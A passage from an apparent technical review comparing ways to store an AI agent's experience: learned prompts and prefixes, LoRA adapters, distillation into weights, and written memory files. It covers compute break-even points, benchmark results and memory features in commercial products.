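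The exact speed-up has little effect on the break-even point, which depends almost entirely on how much compute training and rereading take. A 10-fold saving would put it at 3,200 queries, and even a prefix that took no compute to use would need 2,880. If the history is short enough that a full query takes 1 GPU-second, the break-even point rises to 15,000 queries.

Shepard's figures allow a rough check. Training 50 prefixes took about 600 times as much compute as answering the 14,000 test questions that followed from compressed memory, so each prefix took as much as 168,000 of those answers. If answering from the full text takes 26.4 times as much compute, each use of the compressed memory saves the equivalent of 25.4 compressed-memory answers, and a prefix recovers the compute spent training it after about 6,600 questions. This averages over training runs of very different sizes, but it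 suggests that the break-even point is in the thousands of questions.

If the history grows every day and a developer retrains the prefix each night, each run has to recover its cost before the next one. That takes 3,000 queries a day, or about two a minute around the clock. In Shepard's experiments, updating the previous prefix with only the new material cost a fifteenth as much as training from scratch, but after thirteen rounds the prefix was no better than one that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the old training data preserved accuracy at about half the cost of training from scratch, which 1,500 queries a day would recover.

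Ordinary prompt caching, which skips prefill by loading a saved cache, changes the comparison more. As Shepard points out, building the cache takes one reading of the history, and the first reuse makes up for it. The cache also works well for a history that only gets longer, because adding text at the end leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged. Suppose that prefill accounts for 4 of the assumed 5 GPU-seconds. Each query then takes 1 GPU-second with the saved cache and 0.04 with the trained prefix, so the prefix must serve about 15,000 queries before it saves more compute than its training used. If the prefix is retrained from scratch every night, it must serve about ten queries a minute to reach that number.

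An agent is likely to read its history once at the start of a task and keep it cached for the remaining steps, so the fairer break-even figure is 15,000 queries rather than 3,000. If every decision counts as a query and each task takes fifty steps, that means 300 tasks rather than 60. A company running many agents on one shared history could complete that many in an afternoon, but one person's assistant, with a private history that changes daily, would probably never reach the break-even point.

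### Compressing in seconds instead of half an hour

These numbers are based on the assumption that making a good prefix takes a long training run. Zweiger and colleagues avoid that training by working on each attention head separately. They keep a small subset of the history's original keys, then calculate what to store with them so that the head's output stays nearly the same.

Keeping fewer keys creates a problem, because attention splits its shares between the history and the current task according to each side's total weight. For a query q, the history's total is

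mass(q) = Σ exp(q · key)

If q is zero, every key contributes 1, so a thousand keys have a mass of 1,000 and twenty have a mass of 20. The model would then give the compressed history far too little attention. Adding a number β to the score of each remaining key corrects this by multiplying the key's contribution by exp(β). In this example, setting β = ln 50 for all twenty keys would restore the total. A standard least-squares calculation then finds the values that best reproduce the head's original outputs for a set of sample queries. This method avoids passing errors back through the whole model, which is the slow part of training.

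Zweiger and colleagues' method was more accurate than cartridges and about a hundred times faster with Qwen3-4B on QuALITY at 50-fold compression, though longer training might have improved the cartridges. Cartridges did better on LongHealth at 100-fold compression. Laguna and colleagues also found cartridges more accurate on their longer texts, while Zweiger and colleagues' method did less damage to answers to unrelated questions.

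Attention matching changes the break-even point substantially. For a 60,000-token text, its timings add up to about 15 seconds for the fastest version and 714 for the slowest. The table uses the same assumptions as before, which are 5 GPU-seconds per full query, or 1 with a saved cache, and a 26.4-fold saving. The attention-matching timings come from a different model and chip, so only the large differences mean much.

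| Method | GPU-seconds to make the prefix | Queries to repay it, rereading each time | Queries to repay it, with a saved cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-study from scratch | 14,400 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Self-study, updating with half the old data | 7,200 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Attention matching, slowest version | 714 | 150 | 740 |
| Attention matching, fastest version | 15 | 4 | 16 |

If a prefix needs only 16 queries to save as much compute as it took to make, it could do so within a single task. Zweiger and colleagues suggest using attention matching to compress a coding agent's history partway through an attempt, but so far they have tried repeated compression only on competition maths problems. Attention matching also aims to reproduce what the model would do with the old text in view. Self-study has the same aim, but developers can more easily adapt it to teach an agent how to act, by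 changing its training conversations.

### The case for simply using longer contexts

If context windows keep growing, developers may not need to compress an agent's history at all. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, presents this view before disputing it. People often say a new employee takes six months to become worth the cost. If a model could hold six months of work in its context and learn well from it, it could gain the same experience without further training. Context windows have already grown enormously, and the optimists see no reason for that to stop.

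The essay replies that a KV cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. It also argues that compression is useful in itself, because a learner that has to discard detail must find the general pattern.

An agent that attempts ten software repairs a day, at the 32,000 tokens per attempt that Belcak and colleagues measured for Opus 4.5, would produce about 40 million tokens in six months (125 working days). That is 38 times the largest context window they list. At Llama 3.1 8B's rate, the cache would take up 5.2 terabytes, which is far too much to be practical. A design that needs only 2% as much, as DeepSeek reports for its V4 models, would use around 100 GB, which a few data-centre chips could hold. So memory looks like a weaker objection than the essay suggests, at least for one agent's history.

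Accuracy is the more serious obstacle. Yen and colleagues found that strong models got worse at inferring a pattern when given too many observations, at lengths far below 40 million tokens. The essay also warns that models may do badly at lengths they weren't trained on. Better training could fix this, and the optimists are right that many supposedly fundamental limits of language models have disappeared with scale.

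There is less evidence that compression produces better generalisation. Dorovatas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their maths prompts, but only the learned prompts in their comparison had a verifier's help. Hardalov and colleagues' prefixes, which are meant to imitate the full text, mostly performed slightly worse than it. The compression called for in the essay also means putting what an AI learns in deployment back into the model's weights, with no separate store.

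## Is a prompt a better place for experience than the model's own weights?

In the most direct test so far, a trained prefix stored documents better than a LoRA adapter of the same size and did far less damage to the model's general knowledge. But that test didn't involve an agent's own history. The strongest results on agents' histories come from changing the weights, and nobody seems to have tried a learned prompt on the same records.

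### Documents stored both ways

A layer of the model multiplies a token's vector x by a weight matrix W. A LoRA adapter leaves W alone and adds a smaller calculation beside it:

output = W·x + B·(A·x)

The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them back to full length. The adapter's rank, r, determines its size. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072.

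Eyuboglu and colleagues trained prefixes and LoRA adapters by self-study and compared them at equal memory. On the Kalamang translations, with about 0.6 GB for each, the prefix scored 4.5 points higher. On the patient records, the model answered 55.6% of questions correctly with the best prefix and 47.3% with the best adapter. The best adapter took up 0.26 GB, and accuracy fell to 41.3% with an adapter of 0.96 GB, the size of the best prefix.

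The difference was larger on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Accuracy fell from 54.7% to 54.3% as the prefix grew, but from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB. The paper's appendix instead gives the adapter's starting point as 60.0%. If that is the score with a small adapter, small adapters lowered accuracy less than small prefixes did. If it is the plain model's score, even the smallest prefix lowered accuracy by more than five points. In both cases, accuracy fell much more as the adapter grew than as the prefix grew.

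The largest adapter had a rank of 1,632, about a hundred times the rank of 16 that Dorovatas and colleagues use. The result is therefore evidence against storing a gigabyte of material in a LoRA adapter, but only weak evidence against using small adapters.

Eyuboglu and colleagues don't know why the prefix was so much safer, but they suggest the reason may be softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares. That would make sense, because the shares add up to one, so a token whose query matches nothing in the prefix can place almost all of its attention on other text. An adapter, by contrast, adds B·(A·x) to the calculation for every token, relevant or not. Laguna and colleagues later tested prefixes on unrelated questions and showed that the prefix's protection is only partial.

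### When there is very little to learn from

Dorovatas and colleagues compared four places to store what a model learned from a single maths problem. They trained each for ten steps with the same reward for agreeing with the majority answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best memory of each kind on the full set of problems.

| Where the experience went | Llama, AMC23 | Llama, AIME24 | Qwen, AMC23 | Qwen, AIME24 |
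|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 20.0 | 3.3 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Soft prompt | 32.5 | 10.0 | 65.0 | 20.0 |
| Trained prefix | 30.0 | 10.0 | 55.0 | 13.3 |
| LoRA adapter | 30.0 | 6.7 | 62.5 | 10.0 |
| All the weights | 27.5 | 6.7 | 60.0 | 13.3 |

The soft prompt was never worse than the others, although it had only about 80,000 trainable parameters and Llama's adapter had 42 million. The prefix, which did well with documents, was no better on average than the adapter. One problem and ten steps may be too little to train a larger memory well. Eyuboglu and colleagues used tens of thousands of generated conversations.

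However, these differences are often tiny. One AMC23 problem is worth 2.5 points, so Llama's soft prompt beat its adapter by a single problem. Choosing the best memory by its test score also inflates the score in every row, especially for the kind of memory whose scores vary most. Results on MATH500, which has more problems, were mixed. Qwen scored 73.4% with the soft prompt and 68.6% with the adapter, while Llama scored 45.0% with the soft prompt and 46.2% with the adapter.

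Adapters did worst when the system had to pick a stored memory for each new problem. With adapters, neither model improved on AMC23 or AIME24. For Qwen on AMC23, three adapters accounted for about 72% of retrievals. In the earlier test, one of them had made no difference, one had fixed a single problem and one had lowered the score. The system's failure to find the right adapter mattered as much as its failure to store anything useful. A soft prompt starts out as the embeddings of its problem, so the system can compare it directly with a new question. It can't compare an adapter's weights with a question this way, so Dorovatas and colleagues had to store a separate search key with each adapter.

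They also write that soft prompts train faster, but their timings support this only for Qwen, where each step took 48 seconds with the soft prompt and 91 with the adapter. For Llama, the soft prompt took 140 seconds per step and the adapter took 70.

### Reciting exact text from an adapter

An agent sometimes needs an exact file path or customer number, and one wrong token makes these useless. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, measured how well LoRA adapters store text word for word. They found that the drop in average loss, ΔL, follows a simple formula:

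ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

Here r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and the other letters are constants fitted for each model and kind of text. Training lowers the loss more with a larger adapter and less with a longer text. The formula closely fit the measurements for both ordinary text and random tokens.

A model can have a low average loss on a text and still fail to recite it. For example, if it gives 999 tokens of a 1,000-token text a probability of 0.999 each and the other token 0.2, the average loss is only 0.0026. But the model will probably get that one token wrong, and it then has to continue from a text that contains the mistake. Tarasov and colleagues found the same kind of collapse when a model recited from a single vector. If the model always outputs its most probable token, a probability above 0.5 for the correct token guarantees that the model outputs it, since no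 other token can be more probable.

Xu and colleagues used this threshold to improve training by concentrating it on the tokens still below one half. After ordinary training, Qwen3-8B with a rank-256 adapter reproduced 47.7% of the tokens in a long text. With the new method, a rank-128 adapter reproduced all of them. So the larger adapter had enough capacity for the text, but ordinary training didn't make full use of it. It is unknown whether a prefix of equal size would hold more, because nobody seems to have stored the same text both ways.

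### Distilling whole histories into the weights

Experience Distillation, a method from Gou and colleagues, trains the model's weights on the teacher's next action in situations from old records, without rerunning builds, tests or laboratory experiments.

Each training example is built from one decision in a record of an earlier attempt. Suppose the record shows an agent reading a bug report, editing one file, seeing the tests fail, and then finding the real fault in another file. The software goes back to the point where the agent had only read the report and has the teacher choose the next action. The teacher is given the outcome of the attempt, so it chooses to open the second file. That choice becomes a training example for the student, which is given the bug report but not the record. The software then returns to what the agent did and repeats the process at the next decision. Each training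 example ends with the teacher's choice, so no environment has to respond to it.

A language model could simulate the environment so the teacher could continue, but the model's mistakes mislead the teacher. In a text game called *Detective*, the model rejected the command to dance and then awarded ten points for it, so the teacher tried singing next. On this game, letting the teacher make up to 100 decisions in a row retained 19.2% of the benefit of having the experience in context, compared with 68.1% for two decisions and 86.7% for one. However, two decisions worked better than one in one of the five games tested.

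Agents' records are long, so using a separate example for each decision would mean processing the same opening repeatedly. Gou and colleagues instead pack a whole record into one sequence, place the teacher's choice before the recorded action at every step, and train only on the teacher's choices. This replaced 4,096 examples with 128 sequences and cut total time more than tenfold, with no loss in the average score. They also condense the records before giving them to the teacher and instruct it to reason at length. On *Detective*, the longer reasoning roughly doubled the retained gain, from 34.9% to 72.5%.

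### What survived on 749 software tasks

The main test used 749 software tasks. The table shows the share of tasks solved in one attempt and the average score on six text games. The retained gain is the part of the benefit that remains when the experience is no longer in context.

| Method | Software tasks | Text games | Retained gain, software | Retained gain, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience in context | 76.4% | 45.6 | 100% | 100% |
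| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 | 64.8% | 93.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the records | 8.0% | 17.8 | 3.8% | −2.6% |
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 | 0% | 0% |

For the software tasks, the retained gain is

(51.4 − 5.3) / (76.4 − 5.3) = 46.1 / 71.1 = 64.8%

With the experience in context, the model solved about 532 more tasks. Distillation preserved about 345 of those additional successes. Plain fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce the same records with all their failed edits and dead ends, preserved about 20.

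With ten attempts per task, the distilled model solved 80.9% of tasks at least once, compared with 86.4% for the model with its experience in context and 31.9% for the model with no experience. By this measure, distillation retained 90% of the gain from experience. The distilled model can usually find the solution but doesn't reliably choose it on the first try.

However, the agent had already practised these tasks. Gou and colleagues collected the experience by running 8 to 12 series of up to ten attempts at each task, and kept a series only if it ended in an accepted solution after more than one attempt. The teacher therefore had a record of a working solution to each task. The 51.4% shows that weights can hold hundreds of specific solutions, which is impressive, but we can't infer much from it about how the agent will do on new tasks.

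Distillation also raised success on 494 software tasks that were absent from the model's experience, from 4.6% to 8.8%, or from about 23 tasks to 44. These tasks were about as hard for the untrained model as the practised ones, so the two gains can be roughly compared. The 4.2-point gain on the new tasks is about a tenth of the 46.1-point gain on the practised ones. Most of the improvement from training the weights seems to have been specific to the practised tasks.

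Knowing the code didn't help either. On new kinds of tasks, success rose by 4.3 points in repositories or libraries the agent had worked with before and by 4.2 points in unfamiliar repositories. If the model had learned useful facts about particular codebases, it should have improved more in the familiar ones, so the improvement on new tasks probably comes from general working habits. There is no result for plain fine-tuning on the new tasks, and it might have taught some of the same habits.

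In another experiment, Gou and colleagues repeated the whole process on six text games. In each round, the agent made four attempts at each game, training put the experience into the weights, and the updated agent started again without its old records. After five rounds, the average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.0. But every round used the same six games, which makes forgetting less likely than it would be for an agent whose tasks keep changing.

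Reinforcement learning did much worse than Experience Distillation despite more practice. It reached 17.7% on the software tasks with 9.6 times as many attempts, and scored 29.9 on the games with 57 times as many. Experience Distillation uses computation in place of some of that practice. Its best software result took about 172 million tokens of text from the teacher, 2.79 times the length of all the records. The retained gain was only 31.8% when the teacher's text was 0.17 times the length of the records.

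### Correcting only the step that went wrong

Gou and colleagues train on situations from old records, which the improved agent may never meet again. The alternative is to let the student attempt the task and have the teacher judge its steps. That worked for Ye and colleagues but failed almost completely in Gou and colleagues' games. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, help explain why the results differ. They sorted maths problems by how often the student solved them in 128 attempts. Judging the student's steps worked well on problems the student already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it had never solved, the student learned very little this way, but it still learned a good deal from solutions the teacher wrote.

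A further experiment with invented facts suggests why. The student took longer to learn a 32-token answer than a four-token one, because the teacher can judge only what the student has written. It can't usefully teach the end of an answer until the student gets the beginning right. When the teacher wrote the answers itself, their length made little difference.

Hao and colleagues combine the two approaches in localized context distillation. The student attempts a task. A copy of the same model then reads the attempt and its feedback, marks the part that went wrong, and writes a hint. The teacher uses the hint to rewrite only that part, continuing from the student's earlier steps. Training teaches the student to produce the rewritten part without the hint.

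| Method (Qwen3-8B) | WebShop (online shopping) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.0% | 22.9% |
| Teacher rewrites the attempt | 43.4% | 18.4% |
| Teacher judges the student's steps | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| Best other method | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| Localized context distillation | 52.4% | 33.1% |

This also addresses a weakness in EvoSC, whose student never trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to. But it requires the student to keep making new attempts in the real environment, which Gou and colleagues were trying to avoid.

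The method changed the weights less than either of the two simpler approaches did, and it changed fewer of them. That should reduce the risk of overwriting other abilities, but the size of a change is only an indirect sign of damage. One could also use the same rewritten steps to train a soft prompt or prefix, since the loss depends only on the student's output.

### Adapters that learn during or between conversations

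Some systems put experience into a small adapter while the agent is in use. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TMEM. The agent works until its context reaches a limit of between 4,096 and 12,288 tokens. It then writes questions and answers about what has happened, trains a LoRA adapter of rank 6 on them, and clears the context, so the adapter becomes its only memory of that stretch. To make this brief training more effective, TMEM fixes the adapter's matrix A in advance, using the directions in which the original weights act most strongly, and trains only matrix B.

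With TMEM, Qwen3-4B scored 41.2 on a measure of word overlap for questions about long chat histories, compared with 36.5 for the best system that kept its memory as text. The lead was smaller on long search tasks, which are closer to an agent's work (26.7 compared with 24.8 when the agent had four questions to answer). Both comparisons were made before Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the agent's note-writing. When they trained the adapter on the raw chat text instead of questions and answers, the chat-history score fell to 10.4. Eyuboglu and colleagues' prefixes and Gou and colleagues' weights also did badly when trained to reproduce raw text, so the training target seems to be the problem, wherever the experience is stored.

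PAM, from *Parameters as Agentic Memory*, rewrites the experience more heavily before training. It cuts a dialogue into overlapping windows and rewrites them in four ways, including one that connects different turns and another that organizes the information as a network. It then trains LoRA adapters on the rewritten text with ordinary fine-tuning. The paper reports that PAM does better on long conversations than systems that only look up text.

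Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, train a separate network in advance to produce adapters, so no training is needed at the time of use. This network reads the frozen model's internal activations for each session, updates a memory of fixed size, and turns that memory into an adapter in one pass. *RPMem* (2026) also decodes an accumulated memory into LoRA parameters.

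The adapter is a poor memory by itself. With Gemma-2-2B on questions about long conversations, it scored 21.9%, while looking up passages of the original text scored 40.6% and combining the two scored 47.7%. The adapter still added four to five points when the model was given exactly the right passages, so it seems to do more than duplicate the text. Only the last step is "instant", because the advance training used up to 900,000 generated examples of conversations.

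### The missing comparison

The learned prompt in EvoSC changed average success by between −0.1 and +1.2 points, while Gou and colleagues' Experience Distillation, which stores experience in the model's weights, added 46 points. This gap doesn't show that weights are a far better place for experience, because the tests were so different. EvoSC's agents faced new tasks and already had written lessons and old trajectories in context, whereas the main test of Experience Distillation repeated tasks with known solutions and started from an agent with no memory. The two papers also used different models and very different amounts of training data.

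Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their soft prompts recovered most of what reinforcement learning had added to the weights. A prompt can therefore reproduce much of the effect of a weight update that taught a skill, but hundreds of separate software fixes may need much more space.

The average software record is 82,400 tokens long. If these records shrank 38.6-fold, like the documents in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, each would need a prefix of about 2,100 positions, or 280 MB in Llama 3.1 8B. By this rough calculation, prefixes for all 749 tasks would fill about 210 GB. The agent could load only the prefix it needed, but it would have to recognize the task first. Distillation into the weights takes no extra space and leaves the model to recognize the task by itself.

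Nobody appears to have trained a soft prompt, a prefix, a LoRA adapter and the full weights on the same agent histories. The teacher's decisions from Experience Distillation would suit this comparison because they don't depend on which of the student's parameters are trained. Researchers could train all four versions on those decisions, then test them on practised tasks, new tasks and unrelated questions. They would need to try several sizes of each, since the best LoRA adapter was much smaller than the best prefix on Eyuboglu and colleagues' patient records.

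### Serving many users and undoing a change

A provider can load a trained prefix with the software that already manages each user's KV cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that serving a different LoRA adapter to every user takes special infrastructure. However, a prefix makes the model attend to extra positions for every token it writes. The rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B that Dorovatas and colleagues tested takes about 84 MB, the same as a 640-position prefix, but adds nothing to the context.

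A developer can also merge an adapter into the weights by replacing W with W + B·A, which avoids the small amount of extra computation needed to calculate the two parts separately. Suri and Manocha do this before their model answers. The merged copy carries one user's experience, so it can't serve anyone else at the same time. Merging therefore suits a company whose agents all share the same experience, but a provider with thousands of customers who each have their own would do better with prefixes.

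Experience stored in a learned prompt is easier to remove than direct changes to the weights, but no easier to remove than a LoRA adapter. Unloading a prefix, or an adapter that the developer has kept separate, restores the original model. The developer can also subtract a merged adapter from the weights if they have saved its matrices A and B.

Changes to the weights are harder to undo than changes to a prompt because later training builds on them. If the second of Gou and colleagues' five rounds had taught the agent a bad habit, a developer could return to the weights saved after the first round, but would also lose the training from the last three. Retraining on the records from those three rounds might bring the habit back, since the agent that produced them already had it. The safe course would be to have the restored agent practise again, which would require new runs in the environment.

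## How does a learned prompt compare with memory that is written down and looked up?

In EvoSC's tests, the written lessons accounted for most of the improvement, and the learned prompt added little. However, written memory only helps if the agent finds the right entry and acts on it, and recent tests show that agents often fail at both. A learned prompt is in the model's input at every step, so the agent can't overlook it, but nobody can quote it or check it entry by entry.

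### Saving an entry and finding it again

The simplest form of explicit memory is replaying old trajectories, as in LifelongAgentBench. It needs no index because it always replays the most recent successes, whatever the new task is.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) saves less text. A language model reads a web agent's trajectories and writes out the routines that recur in them, replacing specific values with placeholders, so that a search for one brand of cat food becomes a search for any product. The agent reads these routines at the start of new tasks. *A-MEM* (2025) uses a more elaborate index. A language model gives each new note keywords, tags and a short description. The software finds the most similar older notes, and the model decides which of these to link to the new note and whether to revise their descriptions.

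To find an entry, most systems use a small separate model that turns each note m and each query q into a single vector. The software then picks the notes with the highest

similarity(q, m) = q · m / (|q| · |m|)

The similarity is 1 when the query's vector and the note's vector point the same way. Vector search can match "the database keeps dropping us" with a note about a connection pool timeout, though they share no important words. Keyword search scores the words the query and note share and gives rare words more weight, which suits file names and error codes. With either method, the chosen notes enter the context as ordinary tokens.

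Notes can be far shorter than the records behind them. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (Lewis, 2026) tested this on six months of one developer's conversations with a coding agent. A small Claude model rewrote each exchange as one or two sentences about what the agent did, plus one distinguishing technical detail, and filed it under a few topics. A simple program added the names of the files involved. The searchable text averaged 38 tokens per exchange, down from 371 in the original, and the whole collection shrank elevenfold. The short text serves only as an index, because each entry points to its original exchange and the search returns that.

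Lewis compared searches over the original text and the short text on 201 queries. Each search's score was the average of 1/rank for the first relevant result, so always ranking it first would score 1 and always ranking it second would score 0.5. The best search over the original text scored 0.745, and the best over the short text scored 0.717, or 96% as high. On the short text, vector search showed no significant loss in any of 20 configurations, while keyword search got worse in all 20. The best result, 0.759, came from combining keyword search over the original text with vector search over the short text.

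Keyword search works less well because rewriting keeps only 27% of the fifteen rarest tokens in each exchange. Lewis argues that people seldom search for the missing tokens, since 96.8% of the vocabulary in the test queries still occurs in the shortened collection. But Lewis drew those queries from messages stripped of tool output and code blocks, where error strings and file paths mostly appear. An agent resuming old work may need these more often than in this test, and it can still find them in the original exchanges. A developer who trains a learned prompt can also keep the transcripts, but the prompt contains no reference to the relevant one.

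### Memory in current products

Anthropic offers its Claude models written memory as a folder of files. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete these files, and the customer's own software carries out each command. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling Claude to check the folder before doing anything else. In the documentation's example, Claude gets a customer service ticket and makes two extra calls before starting work on it, one to list the folder and one to open a file of guidelines.

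Anthropic's September 2025 launch announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, reports that the memory tool, combined with a feature that clears old tool results from the context, improved performance by 39% on an internal set of search tasks. Clearing alone improved it by 29%, so most of the benefit came from removing text.

Anthropic also runs agents for customers on its own servers, where several agents can share a memory store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes separate permissions for each store and a log of which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can also restore earlier versions or delete entries, according to Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents*.

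These stores fill up with duplicates and mistakes, so Anthropic added a process it calls dreaming, which runs between sessions. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, a model reads an existing store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new, tidier store and leaves the old one intact. Dreaming has much the same purpose as training a learned prompt, but it produces text without any training.

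Other companies give the agent less control over its memory. Cloudflare's *Agents that remember* (2026) presents a service that extracts memories from conversations and answers the agent's queries about them. Cloudflare argues that agents with raw access to files waste tokens working out how to store and search them. IBM's system collects general rules from finished tasks, discards those that score poorly on frequency, impact and confidence, and inserts the relevant ones when a new task begins. IBM reports in *ALTK Evolve* that this raised success by 8.9 points on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating several apps through their APIs, and by 14.2 points on the hardest of those tasks.

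### Letting Claude keep its own notes

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent with any kind of memory has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will do next. Its results suggest that current models have become fairly good at this. On database questions from the CL-Bench benchmark, memory raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838 and Sonnet 5.5's from 0.644 to 0.833, according to a Chinese news report on the study, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* (2026).

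Qubit's Hungarian article *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes another Anthropic test, in which two models played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. In about ten thousand steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files containing nearly a million characters and won one badge. At one point it spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files. Fable 5 wrote ten files with 43,000 characters and won four badges. It saved plans and tested rules but not facts it could read off the screen at any time. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model in other ways, so the extra badges can't be credited to its notes alone.

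Later in the game, one wrong note kept Claude from reaching the next city. Claude had recorded that a building at the entrance to a cave was on the far side, so each time it left the building, it believed it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. Anthropic then ran dreaming on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log, found the mistake and corrected it. The agent then went straight into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This correction required both a readable note and a log to check it against.

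Dreaming can also build new structures, such as a wiki of linked pages. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 company documents and graded Claude's answers to 25 questions against a list of criteria. As the number of dreaming sessions grew from 2 to 128, the share of criteria that Claude met using the wiki alone rose from 13% to 48%. Searching the original documents without the wiki still did better, at 54%, but using both together raised the share to 61%.

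*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports a bigger advantage for a wiki on merger questions whose answers were spread over several documents, where the wiki met 87% of the criteria and search alone met 73%. The Korean summary *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) points out that the wiki brought no clear gain when a single document could answer most of the questions. Building and maintaining a wiki also takes computation, and Lorica warns that the wiki can grow larger than the documents it summarizes.

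### The right rule, on 40 occasions out of 154

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a test that measures written notes and trained weights on the same scale. The agent solves grid puzzles, each with a hidden rule that turns an input grid into an output grid. Each demonstration of the rule and each wrong answer carries a penalty of one unit, and a failed puzzle carries a penalty of 16. Over 200 rounds, 25 puzzles come up eight times each, always with a new grid, so the agent can't reuse an old answer. If it remembers the rule, it can solve the puzzle without a penalty.

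Most of the experiments used prime-agent, a harness (the software that gives a model its tools and files and manages its context). With GLM-5.3 Flash as the model, the agent wrote 106 notes, including a written rule for each of the 25 puzzles. But prime-agent showed at most six notes at the start of a session, and it chose them before the model had seen the puzzle. The agent returned 154 times to a puzzle it had a note for, and prime-agent showed it the note 40 of those times.

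On those 40 returns, GLM spent 10.6% of its budget and solved every puzzle. On the other 114 it spent 23.7% and solved 108, hardly better than with its memory wiped, when it spent 24.7% on returns. The average over all 154 is

(40 × 10.6 + 114 × 23.7) / 154 = 20.3%

If the right note had always appeared and had always helped as much, the average would have been 10.6%. Memory saved 4.4 points of a possible 14.1, so more than two-thirds of its potential value was lost because the right note didn't always reach the context. This is a rough estimate, because prime-agent didn't choose the 40 at random and they may have been easier puzzles. GLM could also have looked in the store itself, but it searched or read the store on only 43 of the 154 returns.

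Other harnesses failed at different stages. With GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent kept a note beyond the current session only if the model marked it as global, which Luna never did in 600 sessions. Hermes-agent loaded its stored skills on nearly every return, but they held mostly general advice that didn't reduce the cost. Openclaw moved a note into permanent memory only after the agent's own searches had recalled it several times, which never happened. When Lenton and colleagues asked openclaw to save liberally, it wrote up to 84 notes per run but read the one named for the current puzzle on only one of 329 logged returns.

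Clearer instructions solved most of this. Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it in a folder for that puzzle, and try it first when the puzzle came back. On familiar puzzles, GLM then spent 74% less than it did with its memory wiped, and Luna spent 62% to 72% less, depending on the harness. These results support Cloudflare's view that an agent shouldn't have to invent its own filing system, but they also show that plain files are enough when the agent knows where to look.

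A learned prompt is always loaded, so it would avoid the loss on the 114 returns. But if one prompt held all 25 rules, the model would still have to choose the right one, and it would do so inside the attention step, where no log records the choice. This can work, since TokMem's model chose reliably among its procedure vectors, but each of those vectors had hundreds of training examples.

### What training taught that notes didn't

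The smaller Qwen3.5-9B saved nothing with its own notes, even with the instructions that helped the other models, so Lenton and colleagues had GLM play the puzzles and write notes for it. In a separate experiment, they trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen to imitate GLM's replies in situations Qwen itself had reached. They tested each version on fresh grids from the 25 familiar puzzles and on 100 new puzzles. The table shows the percentage less that Qwen spent than the same system with nothing kept.

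| What Qwen had | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1 | −1 |
| Old demonstrations, replayed automatically | 37 | −1 |
| Its own programs, run automatically | 65 | 3 |
| GLM's notes and programs, to look up with instructions | 34 | −5 |
| All of GLM's files, in every request | 64 | 2 |
| A LoRA adapter trained on GLM's replies | 57 | 29 |

When Qwen had to look up GLM's files, it saved 34% on familiar puzzles. With all the files in its context, it saved 64%, about as much as with training. The files contained the information Qwen needed, and a large part of the problem was retrieving it. But the files came to about 89,000 tokens, and every request had to include them.

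Only the training helped on new puzzles. In another attempt to put the same skill into words, Lenton and colleagues had GLM write Qwen a letter with whatever advice would help most in future, including on unseen puzzles. They put the 1,784-token letter into every request, but it saved nothing on new puzzles.

Some of what Qwen learned from training was how to operate the harness. The untrained model gave up on about two-thirds of the test puzzles, mostly because it didn't produce an action the software could read. After training, it still gave up on 42% of the new puzzles. The untrained model solved between 13 and 26 out of 100 new puzzles. With the playing instructions in its context as text, it solved between 22 and 33, and after training it solved between 47 and 52.

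This is the best evidence so far that trained parameters can hold something that written memory doesn't. But it comes from an adapter, not a learned prompt, and the adapter learned from an unusually rich source, GLM's demonstrations of what to do in each situation. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a soft prompt could hold the same skill, but nobody appears to have trained one on Continual-ARC.

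GLM, a stronger model, also gained nothing measurable from general notes on new puzzles. Lenton and colleagues then gave it 131 of the functions used to build the familiar puzzles' rules, some of which the new puzzles' rules should also use. GLM used them in fewer than a tenth of the attempts.

### Which experience belongs where

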